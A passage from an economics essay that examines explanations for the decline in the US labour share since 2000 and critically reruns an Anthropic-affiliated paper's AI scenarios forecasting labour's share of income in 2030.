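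Labour shares are therefore comparable only within the same series. The direction of change depends less on the measure used. All six measures that Karabarbounis constructed for the United States fell between 1946 and 2022, with trend declines of 4.5 to 9.3 percentage points, and the one closest to the Bureau's fell most.

Labour's share has also fallen in most other countries. Of the 16 largest economies, only Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom had an increase. In the 27 countries with data for 1980 to 2019, the median fall was 6.7 points. Karabarbounis argues that countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have had similar falls for unrelated reasons, and so looks for common causes. This argument is weaker for 1995 to 2019, when the median fall among 57 countries was only 2.5 points, about half the US fall, and labour's share rose in at least a quarter of them.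 Some of the recent US decline therefore probably has causes specific to the United States.

### Which explanations need σ to differ from one

A firm with pricing power sets its price at μ times its marginal cost, where μ is the markup. To sell more it has to lower its price, so an extra unit of output brings in only 1/μ of that price. It therefore stops hiring when the wage equals labour's marginal product divided by μ. Under Cobb-Douglas, this gives

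labour share = (1−α)/μ

Capital's share in the strict sense is α/μ, and the rest of non-labour income is profit. With α = 0.4 and a markup μ of 1.2, workers receive 50 percent of income, capital 33 percent and profit 17 percent.

Employers may also have power over wages. If they pay workers 1/θ of what an extra hour brings in, labour's share falls by the factor θ as well. Karabarbounis combines these with a CES function:

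labour share = (1/(μθ)) × (1 − α^σ × (A_K/(μR))^(σ−1))

Here R is the rental rate, A_K is the effectiveness of capital and α is the CES weight. When σ is one, the term containing A_K and R equals one, so labour's share is (1−α)/(μθ). Labour's share can therefore still fall under Cobb-Douglas if α, markups or employers' power increases.

| Explanation of the fall | What changes | Does it need σ above one? |
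|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or more effective capital | R or A_K | Yes |
| Automation | α | No |
| Offshoring | α in domestic production | No |
| Higher markups | μ | No |
| Weaker bargaining power | θ | No |
| Growth of firms with low labour shares | The average across firms | Depends on why they grew |
| New accounting rules | Measured output | No |

How large would each change have to be to explain the fall by itself? The next table covers the fall from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to the 52.8 percent first published for mid-2026. (Ending at 53.0 percent instead hardly changes the results.)

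| If only this changed | Required change |
|---|---|
| Markups, with σ = 1 and fixed exponents | A rise of 21% |
| Capital per worker, with σ = 1.25 | Roughly a tenfold rise |
| Automation, with σ = 1 | 17% of labour's tasks move to capital |

### Cheaper capital

The only explanation for the falling labour share that directly contradicts Cobb-Douglas is that capital became cheaper and σ is above one. Its main support comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman, who estimate σ at 1.25 and attribute about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper investment goods.

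The ratio of capital's share to labour's rose from 36.1/63.9 to 47.2/52.8, a factor of 1.58. At a σ of 1.25, that ratio grows with capital per worker to the power of 0.2, so capital per worker would have to rise by a factor of 1.58 to the fifth power, or about 10.

Capital per hour of work in the US has probably less than doubled since 2000, because output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year and Karabarbounis describes the ratio of capital to output as stable. With a σ of 1.25, even a doubling would lower labour's share only to about 61 percent. For a doubling to explain the whole fall, σ would have to be about 3, far above any credible estimate.

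A tenfold rise in capital per worker would also have reduced the rental rate by about two-thirds. Investors would have earned much lower returns unless machines and buildings had also become about two-thirds cheaper. But Phillips reports that the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations to be high by historical standards, and higher since the pandemic than before it.

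Karabarbounis still prefers technological explanations and a σ above one. He argues that estimates from individual firms or industries are too low because customers also switch between industries and countries. In an extreme case, one firm uses only workers and a competitor uses only machines. Neither can substitute one for the other, but if machines improve, the competitor gains customers and labour's share of the firms' combined income falls. This is a fair criticism of low estimates, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the required rise in capital and the actual one.

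If σ is below one, the fall in labour's share is harder to explain. With a σ of 0.7, a 25 percent fall in the relative price of capital would have raised labour's share from 63.9 to about 66 percent, so the other causes would have to account for a fall of 13 percentage points instead of 11.

### Automation and offshoring

In the simplest task model, labour's share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. A net fall from 64 to 53 tasks out of 100, after counting any new tasks for people, is enough to account for the decline even if σ stays at one throughout. That is a loss of about 0.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year.

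Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data give a rate of about half that. Displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35 points a year between 1987 and 2017, which over 26 years would lower labour's share from 63.9 to about 58 percent. Even this may overstate the fall, since higher markups can be misclassified as automation under their method.

Offshoring has a similar effect without any new machines. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 dollars of value added, of which 64 go to workers and 36 to capital. It closes an assembly line that costs 20 dollars in wages and buys the same work from abroad for 20 dollars. Its domestic value added is now 80 dollars, of which workers receive 44, so labour's share falls from 64 to 55 percent. An economist who looked only at the domestic accounts would see a higher α.

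In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that labour's share fell more in US industries that were more exposed to imports. They calculated that imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over 25 years. The calculation relies on a correlation across industries, and imports may have grown most in industries that were also automating.

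Karabarbounis makes a different objection. If rich countries specialise in capital-intensive production and poorer ones in labour-intensive production, labour's share should rise in the poorer ones, but it fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand. A possible reply is that work that is labour-intensive by American standards may be capital-intensive by Mexican ones. Karabarbounis considers the role of globalisation an open question, partly because globalisation also lowers the price of imported machines and exposes firms to more competition.

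### Markups and dominant firms

With fixed exponents, labour's share is inversely proportional to the markup, so a fall in the share from 63.9 to 52.8 percent requires the markup to rise by 21 percent. Studies disagree about whether markups rose that much. The last column applies each estimate to a labour share of 63.9 percent.

| Study | Estimated rise in markups | Implied labour share |
|---|---|---|
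| Karabarbounis and Neiman, worldwide | About 6% | 60% |
| Barkai, United States | About 17% | 55% |
| De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, United States | From 20% to 60% above cost | 48% |

These studies cover different periods, some of which began around 1980, so not all of the increase belongs to the years since 2000.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) found that the cost of the goods firms sell has fallen sharply relative to their revenue over 40 years. They interpret this as a rise in markups, the gap between price and marginal cost. A small group of firms with very high markups accounts for most of the increase. Karabarbounis agrees that markups have risen but says the size of this estimate "does not make economic sense". With fixed exponents, a rise that large would have made labour's share about 5 points lower than it is now, which is a reason to doubt the estimate.

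Simcha Barkai (2020) instead estimated what firms' capital should have cost, given interest rates, depreciation and prices, and treated the remaining non-labour income as profit. The weakness of this method is that it counts any capital cost missing from the estimate as profit. If firms own valuable software or know-how that the accounts leave out, or if investors demand more compensation for risk than he assumed, the true rise in markups is smaller than his method implies.

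Labour's share can also fall because firms that pay out little of their income in wages grow faster than others. Suppose workers receive 70 percent of income in ordinary firms and 40 percent in dominant ones. If the dominant firms grow from 20 to 40 percent of the economy, the overall labour share drops from 64 to 58 percent, although it hasn't changed in any firm. David Autor and colleagues (2020) call the dominant firms superstar firms. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent (2021) found the same pattern in US manufacturing, where labour's share fell from 62 to 41 percent between 1967 and 2012 but rose by about 3 points at the typical factory.

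Greater concentration doesn't prove that competition has weakened. In the example of one firm with only workers and one with only machines, both can be perfectly competitive. If dominant firms grow because cheaper capital gives them an advantage, the economy behaves as if σ were above one, but growth that comes from better products or the ability to charge more has no bearing on σ.

### Bargaining power

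Under Cobb-Douglas, some kinds of union power have no effect on labour's share. Weaker unions, a popular explanation for the fall in that share, would therefore not necessarily have lowered it. If a union sets the wage and firms then choose how many people to employ, a 10 percent higher wage makes firms cut employment until labour's marginal product is also 10 percent higher, and labour still receives 1−α of output. Losing such a union would lower wages and raise employment without changing labour's share. The share falls only if employers gain power to pay less than workers' marginal product, or if workers used to receive part of the profits and no longer do.

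If employers' power over wages were the only cause, θ would have to rise by 21 percent, just like the markup. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The fraction of employees with the right to bargain collectively has fallen by about 7 percentage points in the average rich country since the early 2000s. But labour's share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where that fraction is high and fairly stable. Minimum wages rose relative to average or median pay in Canada, South Korea and Spain, and labour's share fell there too.

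Karabarbounis cites recent studies of individual employers that find their power over wages declining. He thinks this is plausible because the internet has made it easier to look for another job. But one of those studies, of US manufacturing, finds that employers' power declined only until the early 2000s and has risen sharply since then, so it remains a possible cause of the recent fall in labour's share in the US.

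### Changes in measurement

Some of the decline comes from how statisticians classify income. If a self-employed surgeon's earnings grow much faster than the average employee's pay, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method counts the difference as capital income. Elsby and colleagues attributed about a third of the fall in the official series up to the early 2010s to this method. The method can't explain the whole decline, because labour's share has also fallen in corporations, which have no self-employed owners in the accounts. Between 1996 and 2022 the corporate share fell by 3.3 percentage points a decade, a faster fall than in any of Karabarbounis's other measures.

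Rising depreciation can also lower labour's share of gross income. Computers and software lose value faster than buildings, so more of gross income now goes to replacing them. If workers always receive 75 percent of income after depreciation, a rise in depreciation from 15 to 17 percent of gross income lowers their gross share from about 64 to 62 percent.

The largest measurement effect may come from intellectual property. The US accounts used to count software and research as running costs and now count them as investment. Suppose a firm produces 100 dollars of value added and pays its workers 64, including 8 to staff who write software for its own use. Under the old rules, labour's share is 64 percent. Under the new rules, the software counts as another 8 dollars of output, so labour's share falls to 64/108, or 59 percent.

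Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found that this change accounts for the entire long-run fall in the US labour share. If software and research still counted as running costs, the share would have been roughly constant, as Cobb-Douglas implies. Karabarbounis defends the new rules by arguing that software and research, like machines, bring their owners income for years. That seems right, and it is especially important for AI, which consists largely of software and research. A labour share that is constant only when these are counted as running costs is therefore little help in forecasting AI's effect.

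Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve similarly said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjustments. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) covered the speech.

If markups rise by 10 percent and 9 percent of labour's tasks move to capital, the combined effect lowers labour's share from 63.9 to about 53 percent while σ stays at one. The US data since 2000 therefore refute Cobb-Douglas with fixed exponents and constant markups, the version that implies a constant labour share. They are weak evidence that σ differs from one, and even weaker evidence that it is above one.

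### How much of the fall AI could have caused

Most of the decline came too early for recent AI to have caused it. About two-thirds of the fall in labour's share since 2000 had happened by 2017, and about 85 percent had happened by early 2024, when ChatGPT had been available for little more than a year. The remaining 1.7 percentage points came in the period when many firms could have used generative AI.

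AI is unlikely to account for all of the 1.7-point fall, because labour's share was already falling by about 0.4 points a year between 2000 and 2017 and 0.3 points a year between 2017 and early 2024. Since then it has fallen by nearly 0.7 points a year. If the older causes had continued at either earlier pace, they would explain 0.7 to 1.1 points of the fall, leaving 0.6 to 1 point for all new causes, including AI. AI's contribution could be larger if the older causes have weakened.

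Inflation is another new cause of the fall in labour's share, which drops whenever prices rise faster than labour costs per unit of output. In the second quarter of 2026, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent and unit labour costs at 1.9 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, describes the inflation of that spring and summer as driven by oil. Mining and oil companies pay only about a third of their value added to workers, so labour's overall share falls when higher oil prices move income towards them. Wages may catch up with prices later.

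Roytburg also quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the timing.

The income of AI capital gives another rough limit on how much AI could have lowered labour's share. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, which uses data up to 2024, AI capital receives 1.3 percent of output. Even if all of that had come out of wages, labour's share would have fallen by only 1.3 percentage points. AI capital's share is probably higher now, given how much firms have invested since.

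Much of that investment has had little direct effect on labour's share so far. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of 450 billion dollars in mid-2026, up from about 50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server adds equally to investment and imports, so buying it changes neither GDP nor labour's share. The share changes when the server starts to earn income or replace workers.

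AI could also have lowered labour's share without replacing anyone, by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Corporate earnings grew by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GDP in current dollars grew by 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Neither figure separates AI suppliers from other businesses, such as oil companies. If AI suppliers' profits come mainly from scarce chips, they reflect a rise in markups that competition could reverse. The fall in labour's share is more likely to last if AI has started taking over work, which would change α.

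## How the choice of model changes a forecast for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate US workers' share of income at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. Labour's share falls from 60 percent to 59.4 percent in the modest scenario, 56.1 percent in the substantial one and 45.2 percent in the extreme one. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios and don't call them predictions. They use a task model in the tradition of Zeira and publish its equations and inputs, so readers can change one assumption at a time and see how far labour's share moves.

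### The inputs

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario.

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Fraction of AI's work done without a worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

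The percentages weight tasks by what employers paid for them before AI. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of human work and firms use it for 40 percent of that, so AI takes part in 12 percent of human work. It does three-quarters of this alone, which moves 9 percent of human work to capital. New tasks for people replace a quarter of that 9 percent, so the net loss is 6.75 percent of human work.

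The starting values for mid-2026 are 14 percent of tasks affected and 10 percent use, so AI takes part in about 1.4 percent of human work. The first figure comes from data on how people use Claude, the AI model made by the authors' employer, Anthropic. The second draws on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, although some have a basis in current data. For example, about half of the conversations in Anthropic's chat product look like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use through other companies' software.

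Every scenario also uses a task elasticity, σ_T, of 0.5, so tasks are gross complements. The elasticity of capital supply is 3 in every scenario, which means investors supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate.

### Three effects on labour's share

To a first approximation, the proportional change in labour's share is

−(1−ρ)ψmd + (1−σ_T)ψmda − (1−σ_T)(s_K/s_L)Δr

Here a is the cost saving in logarithms (0.45 in the substantial scenario), s_K/s_L is the initial ratio of capital's share to labour's, and Δr is the proportional rise in the rental rate.

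The first term is net displacement, which lowers labour's share by 6.75 percent in the substantial scenario. Its size doesn't depend on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace.

The second term is Baumol's cost disease, which adds back 2 percent as automated tasks become cheap.

The third term comes from the demand for capital. Automation requires more machines, which raises their rental rate by 4.6 percent. Everything machines do then becomes more expensive, including work they did before AI. Since buyers can't easily switch to other tasks, they spend more on the work machines do, which lowers labour's share by another 1.5 percent.

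### The same scenarios at unit elasticity

If σ_T is one, 1−σ_T is zero and the last two terms vanish. Labour's share is then exactly

60% × (1 − (1−ρ)ψmd)

For the substantial scenario this gives 60 × (1 − 0.0675), or 56.0 percent, compared with the published 56.1. The next table repeats the calculation for all three scenarios and adds the other effects one at a time. It uses the paper's exact formula because the approximation is off by about 3 points in the extreme scenario.

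| Labour share in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas with fixed exponents | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Net displacement only (σ_T = 1) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| With σ_T = 0.5 and a constant rental rate | 59.6% | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| With σ_T = 0.5 and a rising rental rate (published) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Changing σ_T from 0.5 to 1 lowers labour's share by only 1.4 points in the extreme scenario and hardly at all in the others. The second and third effects are large in the extreme scenario, at about 5 and 4 points, but have opposite signs.

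They also nearly cancel at other elasticities below one. The next table shows results from the paper's equations for the extreme scenario, but with workers able to change occupations instantly. This change lowers labour's share from the published 45.2 percent to 44.6 percent.

| σ_T | Labour share | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.6% | +42% |
| 0.5 | 44.6% | +43% |
| 1 | 43.8% | +50% |
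| 2 | 40.0% | +72% |

In this forecast, the elasticity affects output more than it affects labour's share. The opposite was true in the earlier example of doubling the number of machines, because the machines kept doing the same tasks. Here, most of the fall in labour's share comes from machines doing tasks they didn't do before.

The assumptions about automation matter much more. If σ_T is one and the other inputs come from the substantial scenario, raising AI's part in human work from 12 to 30 percent lowers labour's share from 56 to 50 percent. Assuming also that AI does 90 percent of its work alone and that no new tasks for people appear lowers the share by another 6 points, to 43.8 percent.

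### Treating AI as more capital

In the extreme scenario, measured productivity is 13 percent higher than in a world without AI, the capital stock is 56 percent larger and employment is 8 percent lower. A forecaster who put these results into a Cobb-Douglas function with α fixed at 0.4 would find GDP 29 percent higher, close to the published 32 percent. But workers' total income would also be 29 percent higher, while Korinek and colleagues find almost no change, because all of the extra income goes to capital.

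A CES function with a better estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, doesn't solve this problem. If capital grows by 56 percent and nothing else changes, labour's share rises or falls depending on σ, but it never gets close to the task model's result.

| What AI changes | Elasticity | Labour share in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of capital | σ = 0.5 | 70% |
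| Amount of capital | σ = 1 | 60% |
| Amount of capital | σ = 1.25 | 58% |
| Tasks that capital does | σ_T = 1 | 44% |
| Tasks that capital does | σ_T = 0.5 | 45% |

Two economists who agree that σ is one could therefore still differ by 16 percentage points in their forecasts of labour's share in 2030, if only one of them treats AI as a quantity of capital, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* does.

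### How easily the economy can add capital

Korinek and colleagues reran two scenarios with other elasticities of capital supply.

| Capital-supply elasticity | Labour share, substantial | Labour share, extreme | Average wage, extreme, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 41.2% | −9% |
| 3 (published) | 56.1% | 45.2% | +10% |
| 6 | 56.5% | 46.9% | +18% |
| Unlimited | 57.0% | 49.1% | +30% |

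If σ_T were one, labour's share would be 56.0 and 43.8 percent in every row, although wages would still vary. Unit elasticity is therefore a good approximation in the extreme scenario only if capital is fairly scarce. If firms could get unlimited capital at a constant rental rate, assuming unit elasticity would understate labour's share by more than 5 percentage points.

Textbook growth models assume unlimited capital in the long run, because families save until the return on capital falls back to its old level. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, people inherit nothing and have to build up their own wealth, so total wealth rises only if the return is permanently higher. Part of the gain from automation then goes to the owners of wealth, and wages can stagnate even in the long run.

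A later version of that work implies a capital-supply elasticity of about 6, but only after decades. Korinek and colleagues halved it to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but argue that investors around the world finance computing power and can build it within a year or two.

That defence is weak for the extreme scenario. The model's normal capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56 percent increase would be worth nearly two years of GDP, and investors would have to supply almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Even with an elasticity of 1, the extra capital is worth more than a year of GDP. If investors can't supply that much, either the rental rate rises further, which lowers labour's share, or firms automate less than the scenario assumes, which raises it. The model can't predict which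 would happen, because the amount of automation is an input.

Scarce capital hurts workers most when AI replaces them without saving much money. In one example, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI capabilities and use with the extreme scenario's automation share, a capital-supply elasticity of 1 and no new tasks. GDP is 7 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is about 7 percent lower. These figures imply a labour share of about 52 percent, compared with 56 percent in the substantial scenario.

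### What the model leaves out

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates GDP only from the supply side. It therefore leaves out the drop in spending that normally follows job losses and could cause more of them. It also leaves out the demand created by building data centres. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several reviewers wanted the company to state this second omission more clearly. Both omissions make the GDP and unemployment figures less reliable. Their effect on labour's share is harder to predict, because a recession reduces profits as well as wages.

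The model has only one kind of capital, so when AI makes capital scarce, owners of office buildings and owners of chips both earn higher rents. In the extreme scenario, the rise in the rental rate lowers labour's share by about 4 points, and roughly 3 of those points go to capital that was already in use before AI. If the rental rate had risen by the same percentage for AI hardware alone, labour's share would be about 48 percent instead of 45. But the rental rate for hardware would probably rise by more if all the extra demand fell on it.

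The model also assumes that AI does not improve the machines that were already doing tasks before 2024. Korinek and colleagues say this omits a potentially important way of sustaining labour's share. If AI also made that older work 20 log points (about 18 percent) cheaper, and the rental rate rose as published, labour's share in the extreme scenario would be about 49 percent. If σ_T were one, the same improvement would not affect labour's share.

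Robots, by contrast, would lower labour's share. The model limits AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in all other occupations rise 34 percent above where they would be without AI, which would give firms a strong reason to automate physical work. If robots took over a tenth of the work in those occupations, labour's share would fall by about 2 more percentage points at unit elasticity. Korinek and colleagues end their forecast at 2030 mainly because the model omits robotics.

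The models also assume perfect competition. If markups across the economy rose by 5 percent, perhaps because a few companies controlled the best AI, a labour share of 45 percent would fall to about 43 percent.

The starting value of 60 percent is a convention; labour's share in the official series for US businesses is 53 percent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports the fall from 60 to 45 percent alongside that official figure, which could give the impression that labour's share is already halfway to 45 percent. Starting the same calculation at 53 percent gives about 39 percent in the extreme scenario.

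### The authors' employer

Korinek and colleagues wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) argues that the main challenge is to share the gains from growth rather than to stimulate growth, and the extreme scenario illustrates that problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, and in the extreme scenario it reaches 11.9 percent.

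But the paper includes a scenario in which AI barely affects the labour market. One of its authors, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll, commented on an early draft, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

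The employer's interests could have affected which scenarios the authors chose to publish, but they can't change the algebra, and anyone can rerun the model with other inputs. The reliance on Claude data is a separate weakness, since Claude users may not use AI the way other people do.

### Other forecasts

To compare their scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how often it will replace workers. They then ran the answers through the model, taking the reinstatement ratio and capital supply from the substantial scenario. The median labour share for 2030 was 57.2 percent, and the middle half of the results fell between 55 and 59 percent. The respondents didn't forecast labour's share themselves.

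*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* considers scenarios in which an extra 1, 5 or 10 percent of private-sector tasks in the European Union are automated. In the 10 percent scenario, labour's share of all EU income falls by about 8 percentage points if public services adjust to demand and by almost 10 if they don't, even without automation in the public sector. These scenarios are also illustrations and aren't tied to a date. A fall of 10 points would lie between the falls in the substantial and extreme US scenarios.

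In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then settles between about 40 percent, if no new tasks appear for people, and about 60 percent, if new tasks fully offset automation. New tasks would have a similar effect in the extreme US scenario, where labour's share at unit elasticity is 44 percent with no new tasks, 52 percent with one for every two automated tasks, and 60 percent with one for each.

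The largest expert survey of 2026 is harder to compare. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* lists labour's share among the outcomes measured, but the survey's headline results concern growth, work and wealth.

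| US economy | Economists' median forecast | Their median if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year | 3.3% a year |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a probability of 14 percent. If it happened, they expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023.

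US growth over 2025–2029 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 7.6 percent in the extreme one. The economists' main forecast is close to the modest scenario, and even their forecast for rapid AI progress is slightly below the substantial one. Their reasons included slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, which is a long time ago for judgements about AI capabilities.

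More recently, the economists Moll and Alex Imas have also dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, Nolan reports. Moll says such growth would require, among other things, that automation spread far faster than it ever has and that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. The second condition is partly about the task elasticity, and the table of elasticities above shows how much a low value reduces GDP.

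Karger and colleagues also tried to find out why experts disagree about the long run. The disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from those about how quickly AI would improve.

Their growth forecasts can't be converted into forecasts of labour's share, because the same productivity gain can come from replacing workers or from assisting them. In the substantial scenario, AI raises measured productivity by about 3 percent. If AI only assisted workers, the gain would be about the same, but at unit elasticity labour's share would stay at 60 percent.
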